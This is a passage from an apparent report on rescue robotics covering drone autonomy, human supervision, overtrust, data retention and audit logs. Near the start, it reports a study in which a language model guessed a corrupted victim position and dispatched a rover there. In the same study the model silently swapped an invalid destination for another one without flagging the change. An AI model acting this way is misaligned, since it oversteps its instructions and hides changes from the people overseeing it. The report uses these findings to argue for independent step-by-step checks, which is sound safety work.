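In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model obeys the rules it is given. They simulated a drone that looks for a victim and a ground rover that then drives to the victim's position. In one condition, the model, gpt-5.4-mini, received all the rules in its instructions. In another, it received the same instructions, and a separate program with fixed rules checked every step just before a robot carried it out.

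With instructions alone, 23% of the steps that reached the robots were faulty, compared with none when the checking program was used. In one scenario, the drone detected the victim but transmitted a corrupted position. Without the check, the model guessed a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. In a related test with other robots, someone asked for an object to be sent to a rooftop helipad that was not among the known locations, and the model substituted a valid destination without flagging the change.

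The test used a small model and deliberately included faults in 8 of its 20 scenarios, so the 23% is not an estimate of the failure rate in the field. The comparison is still informative because both conditions used the same model and instructions. It supports letting a language model propose steps but requiring separate code to authorise each one. That code can enforce only the rules somebody wrote, so although it can refuse to send a rover to a missing position, it cannot tell whether the shape at a valid position is a person or a rolled-up carpet.

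### Letting the level change during a search

Adjustable autonomy means that a function's level of autonomy can rise or fall during a mission. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents rules for this in a system called CAIRN. CAIRN assigns a probability to each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching around the last known point, and updates the probabilities as drones find clues.

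How much a drone may do by itself depends on how evenly the probability is spread across search strategies. In one example, searching around the last known point has 65%. The drone may act on clues that fit this strategy, but it needs a person's approval to switch to another. In another example, four strategies each have 21–23%, so the drone may switch among them and only has to notify the operator. It may also make short detours by itself, such as taking two minutes to inspect a red object in a tree, but it queues longer ones for approval. Fixed limits on altitude, range, area and battery reserve apply whatever the language model recommends.

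Giving a drone more freedom when the software is less sure makes sense if switching between equally promising strategies causes little disruption, while abandoning a clear favourite disrupts everyone's plan. But a relative's knowledge of the missing person would help most when the software is uncertain, so the notification of a change should include a request for information. The 65% also depends on probabilities that the researchers set partly by their own judgement, and a model can be wrong even when it assigns a high probability.

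Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in a simulation with seven types of lost person, 20 clues and three locations. They report that it behaved as expected but give no failure rates. One of their examples shows why the limits are needed. When the language model was asked twice whether a blue and black bicycle was relevant to a cyclist who had been riding a red one, it answered yes once and no once.

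In their plan for real drones, the ground station calculates the probabilities and runs the language model. If a drone lost its link to the station, it would have no access to the part of the system that works out whether it may act, so it would need simpler rules on board.

### Control when nobody can reach the robot

In response to a debate about autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that meaningful human control requires two things. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, which they call tracking. Its actions must also trace back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible. This account differs from how people often picture human control of a robot, as someone with a finger on a button.

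Neither condition requires a live radio link. A tired operator who approves every suggestion may fail both conditions even with a link. A robot that turns back from a gas leak because its designers and commander wanted it to is responding to their reasons, even without an operator's approval.

Losing the link cuts the robot off from new reasons to change its plan. The commander may learn that the missing family is safe in a shelter, or an engineer may order everyone out of the building, while the robot continues a search that was justified twenty minutes ago. Human control therefore weakens the longer the link is down, and any permission to work without a link should expire.

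The functions also differ in whether people can tell the robot in advance what its decisions should depend on. Driving decisions depend mostly on facts the robot can sense, such as a drop, an obstacle or a low battery. Ranking people depends partly on what other crews are doing and what the commander has just heard from a neighbour, so the robot should not rank anyone while it is out of contact. Handing out supplies falls in between, because a medic can approve a blanket before the robot leaves, but a drink may harm someone with internal injuries.

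A team can test both conditions. To test tracking, it can list ten reasons that would change a commander's orders, switch off the robot's link during an exercise, and count how many of those reasons change what the robot does. To test tracing, it can ask the commander before the exercise what the robot will do in five lost-link situations. If she gets several wrong, she doesn't understand the robot well enough to answer for what it does, even if she is formally responsible for it.

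Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account doesn't settle how many of the ten reasons are enough. Someone who thinks a person must be able to stop a machine at every moment will also reject the account, and would have to keep robots within radio range. Some people trapped in deep rubble would then die because no robot could reach them. Those deaths are hard to justify when the robot is only driving and looking, but the restriction is justified when it moves rubble, because it could kill the person it was sent to find.

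### Stop, return or continue

The robot needs a rule for the moment the link drops, and the commander should know which one it will follow.

Stopping is the simplest rule and the easiest to predict. It suits a robot that is holding a load or touching a person. But a ground robot that stops in a narrow passage may block the next robot, and a hovering drone has to land when its battery runs low and could land on someone.

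A robot that returns brings its pictures back and can go out again. Returning is usually the best rule for a drone in open country, as long as its route home clears trees and cables. In rubble, the way back may have shifted. If the robot has been talking to a trapped person, she will also hear it leave, so it should first tell her that it is going back to report where she is.

A robot that continues after losing its radio link can search places no signal reaches, but it may find someone, get stuck and never report it. Suppose a robot loses its link at the mouth of a passage with ten voids. Each void has a 20% chance of holding one person. In each void, the robot has a 70% chance of detecting a person who is there and a 5% chance of getting stuck for good.

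- If it returns at once, it finds nobody.
- If it searches all ten voids before returning, it detects 1.4 people on average if nothing goes wrong. But it gets out only 60% of the time, so it reports 0.84 people on average.
- If it returns to radio range after five voids, reports and then searches the other five, the average rises to 0.96, though the extra trip takes time.

The limits for continuing without contact should therefore include a deadline for restoring it, as well as a boundary, a battery reserve and a list of permitted functions. A sighting should end the search immediately, because finding a person doesn't help them until a crew knows about it. With two robots, one can stay with the person while the other carries the message. CSIRO's robots did part of this in the DARPA contest. They drove back towards the base to exchange data, passed data to one another for delivery, and could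 drop radio relays to extend the network.

### Why the robot should never report "clear"

If 100 voids each have a 20% chance of holding a person, then on average 20 of them do. A robot with a 70% probability of detection finds 14 and misses 6. It reports no sighting in 86 voids, and 6 of those still hold someone, so the chance that a person is in any one of the 86 is 6 ÷ 86, or about 7%.

In general, if *p* is the chance before the search that someone is there, and *d* is the probability of detection, the chance that remains after a search without a sighting is

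*r* = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

A second, independent search that finds no one lowers the chance that someone is inside from 7% to about 2%. That chance reaches zero only if *p* was already zero or *d* is 100%, and no sensor detects everyone. A robot that reports "clear" is therefore reporting more than its search can establish. If crews left 50 such voids after one search of each had found no one, three or four of the voids would hold someone on average.

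The 2% also depends on the second search being independent of the first. Suppose that 4 of the 20 people lie behind slabs where the camera cannot see them, and the robot finds 14 of the other 16. A second pass with the same camera leaves a chance of about 5%, and further passes could not bring it below 4.8%. Listening for voices or sending in a dog may achieve more than repeating the flight.

This is easy to leave out of software, as CAIRN shows. When a search strategy finds nothing, the system lowers that strategy's probability according to the share of its area that the drones have covered. If the probability starts at 65% and the drones have covered 80% of the area, the published formula lowers it to 27%, which is correct only if the drones never miss anyone. If the probability of detection is 70% and the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, it should fall only to 45%,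 so the formula could send the drones to the lakeshore too early.

A wrong status report can do more damage than a missing one. *IndoorR2X* (2026) tested language-model planning for teams of indoor robots that also receive information from other devices in the building. The robots travelled further but succeeded just as often when the researchers removed some detections, while false status reports significantly reduced success because the planner could make errors it did not recover from. In a search, a false "clear" report removes from everyone's plan a void that would have stayed on the list if nobody had reported on it.

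The requirement can be that after every search, the robot reports the remaining probability that someone is there, with a range and the sensor it used, and that its display never shows "clear" or an equivalent symbol. If the initial 20% is a guess and the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 40%, the probability after one search is between 3 and 17%.

The remaining probability helps commanders decide where to send the next crew, though tired commanders may prefer a simple yes or no. If one search leaves a 7% chance that someone is in a void, any unsearched void with a higher probability is a better place to look next, provided both take equally long and are equally easy to search. Zhou and colleagues recommend that software show what changed, what triggered the change and what remains uncertain whenever it suggests a new plan. The display could read "searched once by camera, about 7%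 remaining, listen next". The commander can still close the sector, but she makes that decision herself, and the map should keep the figure in case a neighbour reports hearing a voice.

To test the requirement, a team can hide dummies in some of the voids on a training site and compare the robot's estimates with where the dummies are. Of 200 voids that the robot gives a 7% chance of being occupied, about 14 should hold a dummy. If 30 do, the robot is overstating how well it searches, and crews relying on its estimates would leave people behind.

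## Making human supervision work under pressure

A display that reads "about 7% remaining" helps only if someone has time to read it and knows enough about the search to act on it. Suppose a commander has slept three hours in two days and four crews are calling her on the radio. A request from the planner to move a drone to another district appears, and she approves it after two seconds. Formally she made the decision, but she couldn't say why the drone should move, and she would probably have approved the opposite proposal too.

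A service can test whether a commander catches bad proposals by mixing a few plainly wrong ones with sound ones during an exercise and counting how many of the wrong ones she approves. If she approves most of them, the service has to change her workload, information or training, because another approval step won't make anyone safer.

### How supervision breaks down

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on well enough to act. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard account, in which a person perceives the relevant facts, understands what they mean and anticipates what will happen next. A drone pilot may perceive that the battery is at 30%, understand that the flight home takes 25%, and still fail to anticipate that a rising wind will use up the rest.

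Workload is the mental effort a task demands. People miss things when it is heavy, and their attention drifts when it is very light. Good results can hide the strain, so a commander who watches only how well a drone flies won't notice that its pilot is close to her limit. In *Nighttime human-supervised drone-delivered automated external defibrillators*, pilots supervised drone flights of 877 metres by day and by night. The drones' performance did not differ significantly, but the pilots reported more mental work in the dark.

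Over-reliance is acting on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a crew skips a cellar because the software marked nothing there. Under-use is the opposite error, as when an image reader stops opening alerts after thirty false alarms and misses one that shows a survivor. A remedy for one error can easily cause the other, since a warning that makes people doubt an unreliable robot may also make them doubt a reliable one. A remedy works only if people follow the robot more often when it is right and overrule it more often when it is wrong.

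### From one robot to fifteen

In the early 2000s, operators struggled to keep track of even one robot. Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, analysed what five operators (three students and two instructors) said to their teammates during a disaster response exercise. As Zhou and colleagues summarise this research, operators spent a disproportionate amount of time working out the robot's state and surroundings, and had trouble matching the camera view to their mental picture of the site. They asked teammates for help with what they could not tell from the screen. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team.

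Five people in one exercise is a small sample, but *National Science Foundation Summer Field Institute for Rescue Robots* (Murphy, 2004) reports that participants in a separate 27-hour exercise also ranked perception and situation awareness as the most pressing problems. They thought recognising things in dense rubble was far beyond what computer vision could do in the near future.

Robots now do much more of their own driving, so researchers have begun to ask how many one person can supervise. Xu and colleagues gave six experienced drone pilots a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D model of a site, with up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. They measured the pilots' situation awareness by interrupting the task to ask what was happening. The pilots could supervise 5 to 10 drones while staying aware of the mission. With more, they stopped following the fleet and mostly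 reacted to alerts.

That range is probably too high for a disaster. The drones followed planned routes around intact buildings, and the pilots were professionals. An operator in a collapsed district would have to handle lost links, changing orders and possible sightings of people.

The pilots also influenced the design. An early version automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it. This made taking control quicker, but the pilots said they lost sight of the wider mission. The final version zooms more gently and lets the pilot steer only one drone by hand, while the others carry on, return or hold their position.

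"Fan-out", a common estimate of how many robots one person can handle, divides the time a robot stays active after an instruction by the time the operator spends on that robot. If each robot works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the estimate is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 robots. But if the operator also needs a minute to work out where the robot is and what it has been doing, the estimate falls to 10 ÷ 3, or about three. Burke observed this problem in Miami, and an operator with several robots loses that minute at every switch. Even three robots may be too many if two need help at the same time.

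In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical because the number of robots an operator can handle depends on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. They studied what happens when the swarm size changes. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of moving drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

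When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, workload tended to stay higher than in clips where the number had not changed. After a small increase, it tended to be the same or lower. With changes of eight or more drones, these workload differences disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Participants may have chosen ratings close to their previous ones, which could explain part of the workload result. Hunt and colleagues also acknowledge that software can spot a missing drone.

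The accuracy result still suggests that, as a precaution, drones returning from charging should rejoin an operator's group a few at a time. If an operator is overloaded, the commander should take several drones away at once. A service can find its own limit by adding robots during a drill until the operator can no longer answer questions about where each one is and what it will do next. The limit in a real search should be lower, to leave room for surprises.

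### Following a robot out of a fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance in an emergency. As Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes it, a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It guided half of the 26 participants in the main experiment badly, sometimes entering the wrong room and driving in circles.

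The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had used to come in.

Following the robot was a defensible choice, because the hallway participants knew was full of smoke and the robot was pointing to an exit, so this isn't clear proof of over-reliance. The results of smaller follow-up trials are more worrying. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. But only about 16 of the project's 42 volunteers took part in the follow-up trials.

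The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Even taken at face value, the fact that all 26 participants followed the robot doesn't rule out about one person in ten refusing to.

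Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited 235 people online to escape a virtual maze under time pressure. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. After the robot performed badly, self-reported trust fell by 53%, and most people who didn't trust it chose to go without it.

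*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may have followed the faulty robot in the building, but not in virtual tests, because they felt in danger. People at risk may also shift responsibility to the machine. But the virtual maze also gave people a separate step to decide whether they wanted a guide, while in the building they opened a door and found a robot already pointing the way. Designers can't remove the danger, but if the separate step explains the difference, they can add one to the way people start using a rescue robot.

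People also follow one another. In earlier simulations cited in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), they often went with the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes another team's test in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. He argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies.

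A student in a smoky building is also quite different from a trained operator. The operators in the Brisbane cave run made the opposite mistake when they distrusted the software and overturned the robots. The evidence shows both errors occur but doesn't let a fire service predict which one its crews will make, so the service has to measure this with its own staff and machine.

### Ten thousand images, five with a person

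Crews can come to ignore a detector even when it works exactly as its maker promised. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 images, 5 of which show a person. The operator can choose between two detector settings, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds checking each alert.

| | Stricter setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging an image with a person | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of flagging an empty image | 1% | 5% |
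| Images with a person flagged, on average | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Empty images flagged, on average | 100 | 500 |
| All alerts | About 104 | About 505 |
| Review time | 35 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Alerts that show a person | About 1 in 23 | About 1 in 103 |

Either setting saves much work, since looking at all 10,000 images for 20 seconds each would take almost 56 hours. But even at the stricter setting, nearly every alert is false, because empty images outnumber the others by about 2,000 to one. After dismissing fifty rocks in a row, a reader expects the next alert to be false too.

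The sensitive setting flags an average of 0.4 more images with a person and adds 2 hours and 13 minutes of review. Fatigue may erase that small gain. If the reader recognises 95% of the people in the short list, but the longer list tires her so much that she recognises fewer than about 87%, the sensitive setting finds fewer people than the strict one. The police officers in Zhou and colleagues' study said that fatigue raises the risk of missed detections, though they did not say by how much.

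If all five images show the same person, even the strict setting will very probably flag at least one. If they show five different people, each has only one chance of being flagged. On average, the strict setting then misses one person in every two searches, and the sensitive setting misses one person in every ten searches. These rates are averages, and some groups are harder to detect than others.

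A service can often use both settings. If they differ only in the detector's alarm threshold, every alert in the strict list is also in the sensitive list. The reader can check the 104 strongest alerts first, send a crew to any sighting, and then continue with the other 400.

Whether she should continue depends on what else she could do with those 2 hours and 13 minutes. She could read the strict alerts from almost four more flights. If the drone still has ground to cover and each flight would take five images of people, she would get 17 flagged images of people instead of 0.4. Even if the new ground held only a tenth as many people, the new flights would be a better use of her time. The weaker alerts make more sense once the drone has covered the whole area, or when several volunteers can share the reading. They also suit a search for someone who is almost certainly dead, because a two-hour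 delay then does less harm than another miss.

The incident commander should make this choice, because she knows how many readers she has and how much ground is left to search. The service should set the permitted range beforehand, using measurements from its own terrain, and give no special weight to the manufacturer's factory setting. Readers should be able to tell the commander that their backlog is growing, but they shouldn't have to raise the threshold on their own to get through it.

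Changing the threshold also changes how likely it is that someone is in a place where the drone raised no alert. If a place had a 20% chance of holding someone and the drone photographed it once without an alert, the chance falls to 0.5% at the sensitive setting and 2.5% at the strict one. The map should therefore update these probabilities whenever someone changes the setting.

### Helping people judge the output

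The confidence scores that software often shows can mislead. If a detector labels a shape "90% person", a reader will assume that nine out of ten such shapes are people, but in the example only one strict alert in 23 comes from a person. A label such as "about 1 in 23 alerts like this was a person" would be more accurate, provided the service has checked the figure in similar terrain.

More explanation doesn't necessarily produce better judgement. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which more detailed displays could improve accuracy but also increased mental load and slowed people down. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself. That helps when the robot is right, but a buyer should also test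 explanations with wrong recommendations, and reject a display that makes them as convincing as correct ones.

Another measure is to have the commander mark the three places she would search next before the planner shows its ranking. She can then compare her choices with the software's proposal, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. This recreates the moment of choice that people had in the maze. No rescue trial appears to have tested it, so the case for it rests on reasoning. It takes perhaps a minute, which is reasonable for a decision that ties up a crew for hours but far too long for each of 505 alerts. For those, the software could occasionally hide its marking and ask the reader to search the whole image, which would also show whether she still looks beyond the area it marks.

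Having one person drive the robot and another read its images has somewhat better support. Burke's operators relied on teammates to interpret what the robot saw, and the Brisbane operators who could steer took longer to open and report detections than those who only confirmed them. Neither study compared one person doing both jobs with two people splitting them on the same search, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Using a second person also leaves a short-staffed crew with one fewer searcher. If the crew can't spare anyone, the driver should stop the robot before examining a possible sighting, or a volunteer elsewhere could read the images if the link is good.

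Touch signals can reduce the demands on an operator's eyes. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), participants monitored autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Touch signals, alone or with visual ones, improved situation awareness compared with visual signals alone, and did not increase workload. The researchers measured both with rating scales, so participants may have felt more aware without noticing more hazards. A wristband that vibrates for a low battery or a lost link would be cheap to try, but a service should test it on people wearing gloves and climbing over rubble. It should also reserve vibration for a few urgent events, because people would soon take off a wristband that buzzed for all 505 alerts.

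### Training with a robot that fails

The fire experiment suggests that showing people a robot's mistakes in a calm setting may not stop them from trusting it too much in an emergency. According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The maze experiment suggests that a bad experience can also put people off using a robot. A training course with only one dramatic failure could therefore leave a crew's trust unchanged or make them too suspicious.

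Crews should train under time pressure and heavy radio traffic, with a robot that is usually right and sometimes wrong. The trainer might feed in a false position, freeze the picture, or make the detector miss a dummy in plain view. Afterwards, the crew reviews the recording to see where it followed a wrong output and where it rejected a correct one. Both count as errors. If the score counted only the faults caught, a crew could get full marks by rejecting every output and leaving the robot unused.

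People also have to learn to recognize failures. In pilot tests for the maze experiment, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others didn't realize that a robot was stuck against a wall. It is just as easy to mistake a frozen video image of an empty room for a live one, so training should include faults that look like normal operation.

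Training can cover moral decisions as well. Battistuzzi, Grassi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Ethics Training in Disaster Robotics*, built an interactive text-based simulation for rescuers who work with robots. It uses case-based learning, in which people work through a realistic case, here one that covers fairness, excessive expectations, labour replacement, safety and trust. The case does not cover privacy or responsibility, the other two themes from the earlier review of six papers.

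The researchers tested the simulation's usability. Such a test can show whether people understand the screens and can work through the case, but not whether rescuers will recognise an ethical problem at a disaster site or handle it better. To find that out, a service could give the simulation to half of its crews, run a field exercise some months later, and have assessors judge the crews' decisions without knowing which crews had the training. Reading text on a screen also puts people under little pressure, so the simulation is better used to prepare for a drill than to replace one.

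### Keeping the skill to search without the system

Workshop participants feared that software would take tasks and decisions away from dispatchers, and a crew that depends on the system may eventually be unable to do those tasks without it. *I think, therefore I hit*, a study of aviation tasks, notes that people usually keep motor skills for years, but cognitive skills fade much faster and need constant refreshing. A firefighter who has searched with a planner for years may therefore still climb and dig well. But when the batteries are flat or the network is down, she may discover that she has trouble dividing a map into sectors or deciding when to give up on a street.

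Defenders of these systems argue, plausibly, that drills without them preserve the skill, and airlines already give pilots recurrent training. However, a drill preserves only what the crew practises in it. If the trainers switch off the planner but hand out a ready-made sector plan, nobody practises planning. The crew has to run the search from the first report to the decision to stop, with the same shortage of time and people as in a real case.

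New members are a harder problem, because drills can't preserve a skill they never learned. In Norway, where volunteers now fly drones in almost every search, a recruit may go years without joining a search without one. These recruits need to learn the manual method first, and probably need more practice than veterans. Volunteers with jobs and families have to fit this training into the same few evenings in which they learn to use the drone.

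Crews only need to preserve the skills they would use if the automation failed. The service should list the tasks a crew would have to take over, such as keeping a paper map of searched sectors, estimating where a missing person would go and steering a robot by hand. Crews don't need to practise reading 10,000 images unaided, because if the detector failed they would search the most likely places on foot rather than spend 56 hours on the images.

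Nobody seems to have measured how quickly rescue crews lose these skills, so any fixed schedule for drills is a guess. A service could start with two drills a year and record how long the crew takes to produce its first search plan and how many hidden dummies it misses. If the results get worse from one drill to the next, the gap between drills is too long. If they remain poor with more drills, the service should plan for a system failure as it would for a missing crew, with a neighbouring service on call and a spare system in the van.

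## What the robot records and who answers for errors

Suppose a neighbour finds an injured man in a street that a drone searched the day before. Investigators will want the drone's images, to see whether he was visible, and a record of who sent the crew elsewhere. But the same images may show him bleeding and half-dressed, the inside of the flat next door, and a firefighter making a mistake. Keeping everything would expose the people the rescue service came to help, but the service can't explain its errors if it deletes everything. It therefore has to decide what to record at the same time as it decides who answers for errors.

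### What a search collects

*Rescue mission*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes a drone that looks for lost hikers with a thermal camera, a phone-signal sensor and GPS. People on the ground may not know that the drone is collecting their data, and a full rescue system collects even more.

| Data | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|
| Video | Injured people and the dead, if the pictures spread. Owners of damaged homes, if burglars learn what is inside. |
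| Heat images | People sheltering where they are not allowed to be, because the images show which buildings are occupied at night. |
| Sound | Trapped people, who may tell a medic about an illness or leave a last message for someone. |
| Location and phone signals | Everyone nearby with a phone, including someone hiding from a violent partner. |
| Rescuers' stress and position | Firefighters, if an employer uses the data to judge their performance. |

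Firefighters told Mioch and colleagues that they feared this last use. Sensor data can show that someone departed from protocol without showing why. Participants suggested personal data safes, which firefighters would control but which could open to their commander when lives are in danger.

The EU's 2024 AI Act already limits such monitoring by banning software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains that an employer may measure stress if it creates a specific danger, for example when people handle dangerous chemicals, but may not use the data to assess performance. A stress warning for a firefighter during a storage tank fire could therefore be lawful, but using the same data to report on the firefighter's career prospects would be hard to defend. Fatigue falls outside the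 ban because it is a physical state. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding.

### When rescue footage reaches a court

Harbers and colleagues argue that saving lives usually outweighs the loss of privacy, but their argument depends on the data staying with professional rescuers and being used only for the rescue. That condition is no longer met if footage reaches a court.

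*Intersecting social identity and drone use in humanitarian contexts* (Kordoni, Levine and colleagues, 2025) examines 11 asylum and deportation cases from 2015 to 2021 in which drone footage of rescues at sea became evidence. Prosecutors used clips of defendants driving boats to argue that they were traffickers. In two cases the defence used footage to confirm the routes survivors had described. The researchers selected cases that involved drone footage and studied the court documents, so they can't say how often this happens or whether the footage changed a verdict. Still, the cases show that a recording made during a rescue can later help to deport someone.

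A fire service can forbid its crews to give pictures to reporters and can refuse informal requests from the police, but it can't promise that a judge will never order it to hand over a recording. If people expect such an order, some may hide from the drone. Kordoni and colleagues note that displaced people may already associate drones with military surveillance.

Deleting all the footage would keep it from prosecutors, but also from survivors whose accounts it supports. *Ethical Considerations Associated with "Humanitarian Drones"*, a review of 47 articles by Wang, Christen and Hunt (2021), found that privacy had already received extensive attention. Kordoni and colleagues think ethical frameworks still neglect how footage affects decisions after the rescue.

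Harbers and colleagues' argument is strongest during the search, when a picture may help a crew find someone. Once the search is over, the service needs another reason to keep the picture, such as an inquiry into a death.

### What European data protection law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation process personal data when this is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which in practice means their life or physical safety. Its recitals give natural and man-made disasters as an example. If an organisation processes one person's data to protect another person's life, it should rely on this ground only if no other legal ground clearly applies. A public fire service will often have another ground, because rescue is its legal task.

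Stricter rules apply to health data and to biometric data used to identify people. The vital-interests exception to these rules applies only when the person the data describe is physically or legally unable to consent, so it can apply to an unconscious woman but not to a neighbour who walks past the camera.

None of these grounds lets a service use the data however it likes afterwards. DroneRules.eu's *Rescue mission* (2020) explains that an organisation can't reuse rescue footage for an incompatible purpose, such as studying a park's visitors for marketing, and shouldn't keep people identifiable for longer than it needs to. Suppliers will want real rescue images to train their detectors, especially as some training sets contain no children. Sharing those images could save lives, but training is a new purpose, so the service needs a legal basis for it before it shares anything.

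The GDPR doesn't cover data about the dead, though national law may. A rescue service that wants to keep pictures of bodies from spreading should therefore write its own rule.

Too much caution about sharing data also causes harm. In the response to the 2005 London bombings, agencies misread data protection law and failed to share information, which led to mistakes. Crews should know before a disaster what they may send to a hospital or another rescue team.

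### What to keep and what to delete

The service should keep all search images for a limited time and restrict who can open them. Keeping only the images in which the software detected someone would also protect privacy, but it would discard the evidence an inquiry needs when the software misses a person.

The periods below are illustrative, and a service would have to check them against national law.

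| Data | Where it is stored | Who can open it | When it is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All search images | Encrypted on the robot, then on the service's own server | The search team during the search; afterwards two authorised reviewers together | After 90 days, unless someone was found late, died or is still missing in that sector, or a family complains |
| Conversations with trapped people | Nowhere by default | The medic, live | The medic transfers what matters to the patient's record |
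| Phone signals | On the search computer | The person leading the search | When the search ends, except for signals from a person who is still missing |
| Stress data | In the firefighter's data safe | The firefighter, and the commander during the incident | After the shift, unless the firefighter keeps them |
| Log of commands and software decisions | On a separate server | Investigators and the service; families can request entries about their relatives | After ten years |

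If the robot does not record conversations, an inquiry cannot check what the crew promised a trapped man. The log can still note, without storing any audio, that someone promised to return within the hour.

The service should also hold its own copies of the images and the log. If they exist only on the supplier's server, a company that may be partly to blame controls the evidence.

### Face recognition in searches for missing people

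Most searches don't need face recognition, because a crew will dig for whoever is under the rubble. A detector that marks people without comparing them with a database of known faces or bodies doesn't identify anyone, so the rules on biometric identification don't apply to it.

Face recognition might help find a particular person, such as a man with dementia walking through a busy town. But if cameras scan 20,000 faces and wrongly match one in a thousand, they will produce about 20 false matches and at most one correct match.

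Article 5 of the AI Act, in the 2024 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bars law enforcement from using "'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces" unless this is "strictly necessary" for one of three objectives. The first is "the targeted search for specific victims of abduction ...".

This wording alone doesn't permit the police to scan a crowd. They have to meet several other conditions:

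- Their country must have passed a law that allows this use. Without one, the ban applies in full.
- They may only confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, within limits on time, area and the people affected.
- They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case, they can register it later.
- A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they have to stop at once and delete the data and results.
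- They must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

A match alone can't justify a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

Many searches for missing people involve no suspected crime, and some countries then treat the search for a vulnerable person as an administrative matter. The European Commission says that the AI Act's ban doesn't apply to such a search, but the GDPR does. If the system scans faces on a shopping street, the GDPR's vital-interests exception hardly covers the thousands of shoppers, because they can consent, even if the missing person may be unable to. The searchers would probably need a specific national law.

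The ban also covers only live identification, so the police can search older recordings under the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission regards a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. That test works for a suspect at a railway station, but it doesn't settle how to treat an hour-old picture of someone who can't move.

Finding a missing adult can also harm her. The Commission's guidelines note that adults have a right to disappear, and a woman may have left home to escape her husband. Searchers should check that she is safe and ask her what they may tell her family.

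### A log that shows who decided what

The log should record commands, software results and what people saw on their screens. For each image, it needs only the image's number and a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the image file, and not the image itself. If someone later alters the image, its hash will no longer match the one in the log.

Hashes can make tampering with the robot's log evident. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the rescue service should send the latest one to an outside body every few minutes, or as soon as the connection returns if it has dropped. Hashes can't show whether an entry was true when somebody made it.

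The sample record below is about the injured man described at the beginning. He was in sector B7, where crew 4 was standing by. The numbers after "operator" and "commander" stand for names in a separate list.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Drone 2 | Starts heat-camera search of B7 at 60 metres. Sensor reports dust. |
| 14:09:41 | Detector 3.2 | Finishes 212 images. Alarm threshold 0.60, set by the service. Highest score 0.41, image 118. No alert. |
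| 14:09:43 | Planner 1.8 | Lowers the chance that someone is in B7 from 20% to 11%. Probability of detection 0.50, from the supplier's manual. |
| 14:11:20 | Operator 7 | Opens 3 images, not including 118. Accepts the result. |
| 14:19:02 | Commander 1 | Moves crew 4 to C2. Screen shows C2 28%, B7 11%. Reason: voices reported in C2. |
| 15:40:12 | Commander 1 | Moves crew 4 to D1. Screen shows D1 15%, B7 11%. Accepts the planner's order. No reason given. |

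The neighbour finds the man the next morning, and surgeons have to amputate his leg. Image 118 shows him.

Commanders should have to record a reason in the log whether they accept or reject the planner's proposal. If only a rejection requires an explanation, a tired commander has an incentive to agree. Participants in Mioch and colleagues' focus groups were already unsure who would be liable if a responder went against a system's advice and turned out to be wrong.

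Rescuers may dislike the log for the same reason they dislike stress sensors. A fire service can partly address this by separating its learning review from disciplinary proceedings, just as aviation safety investigators look for causes and leave blame to others. However, a court may still demand the log.

### Who answers for the man in B7

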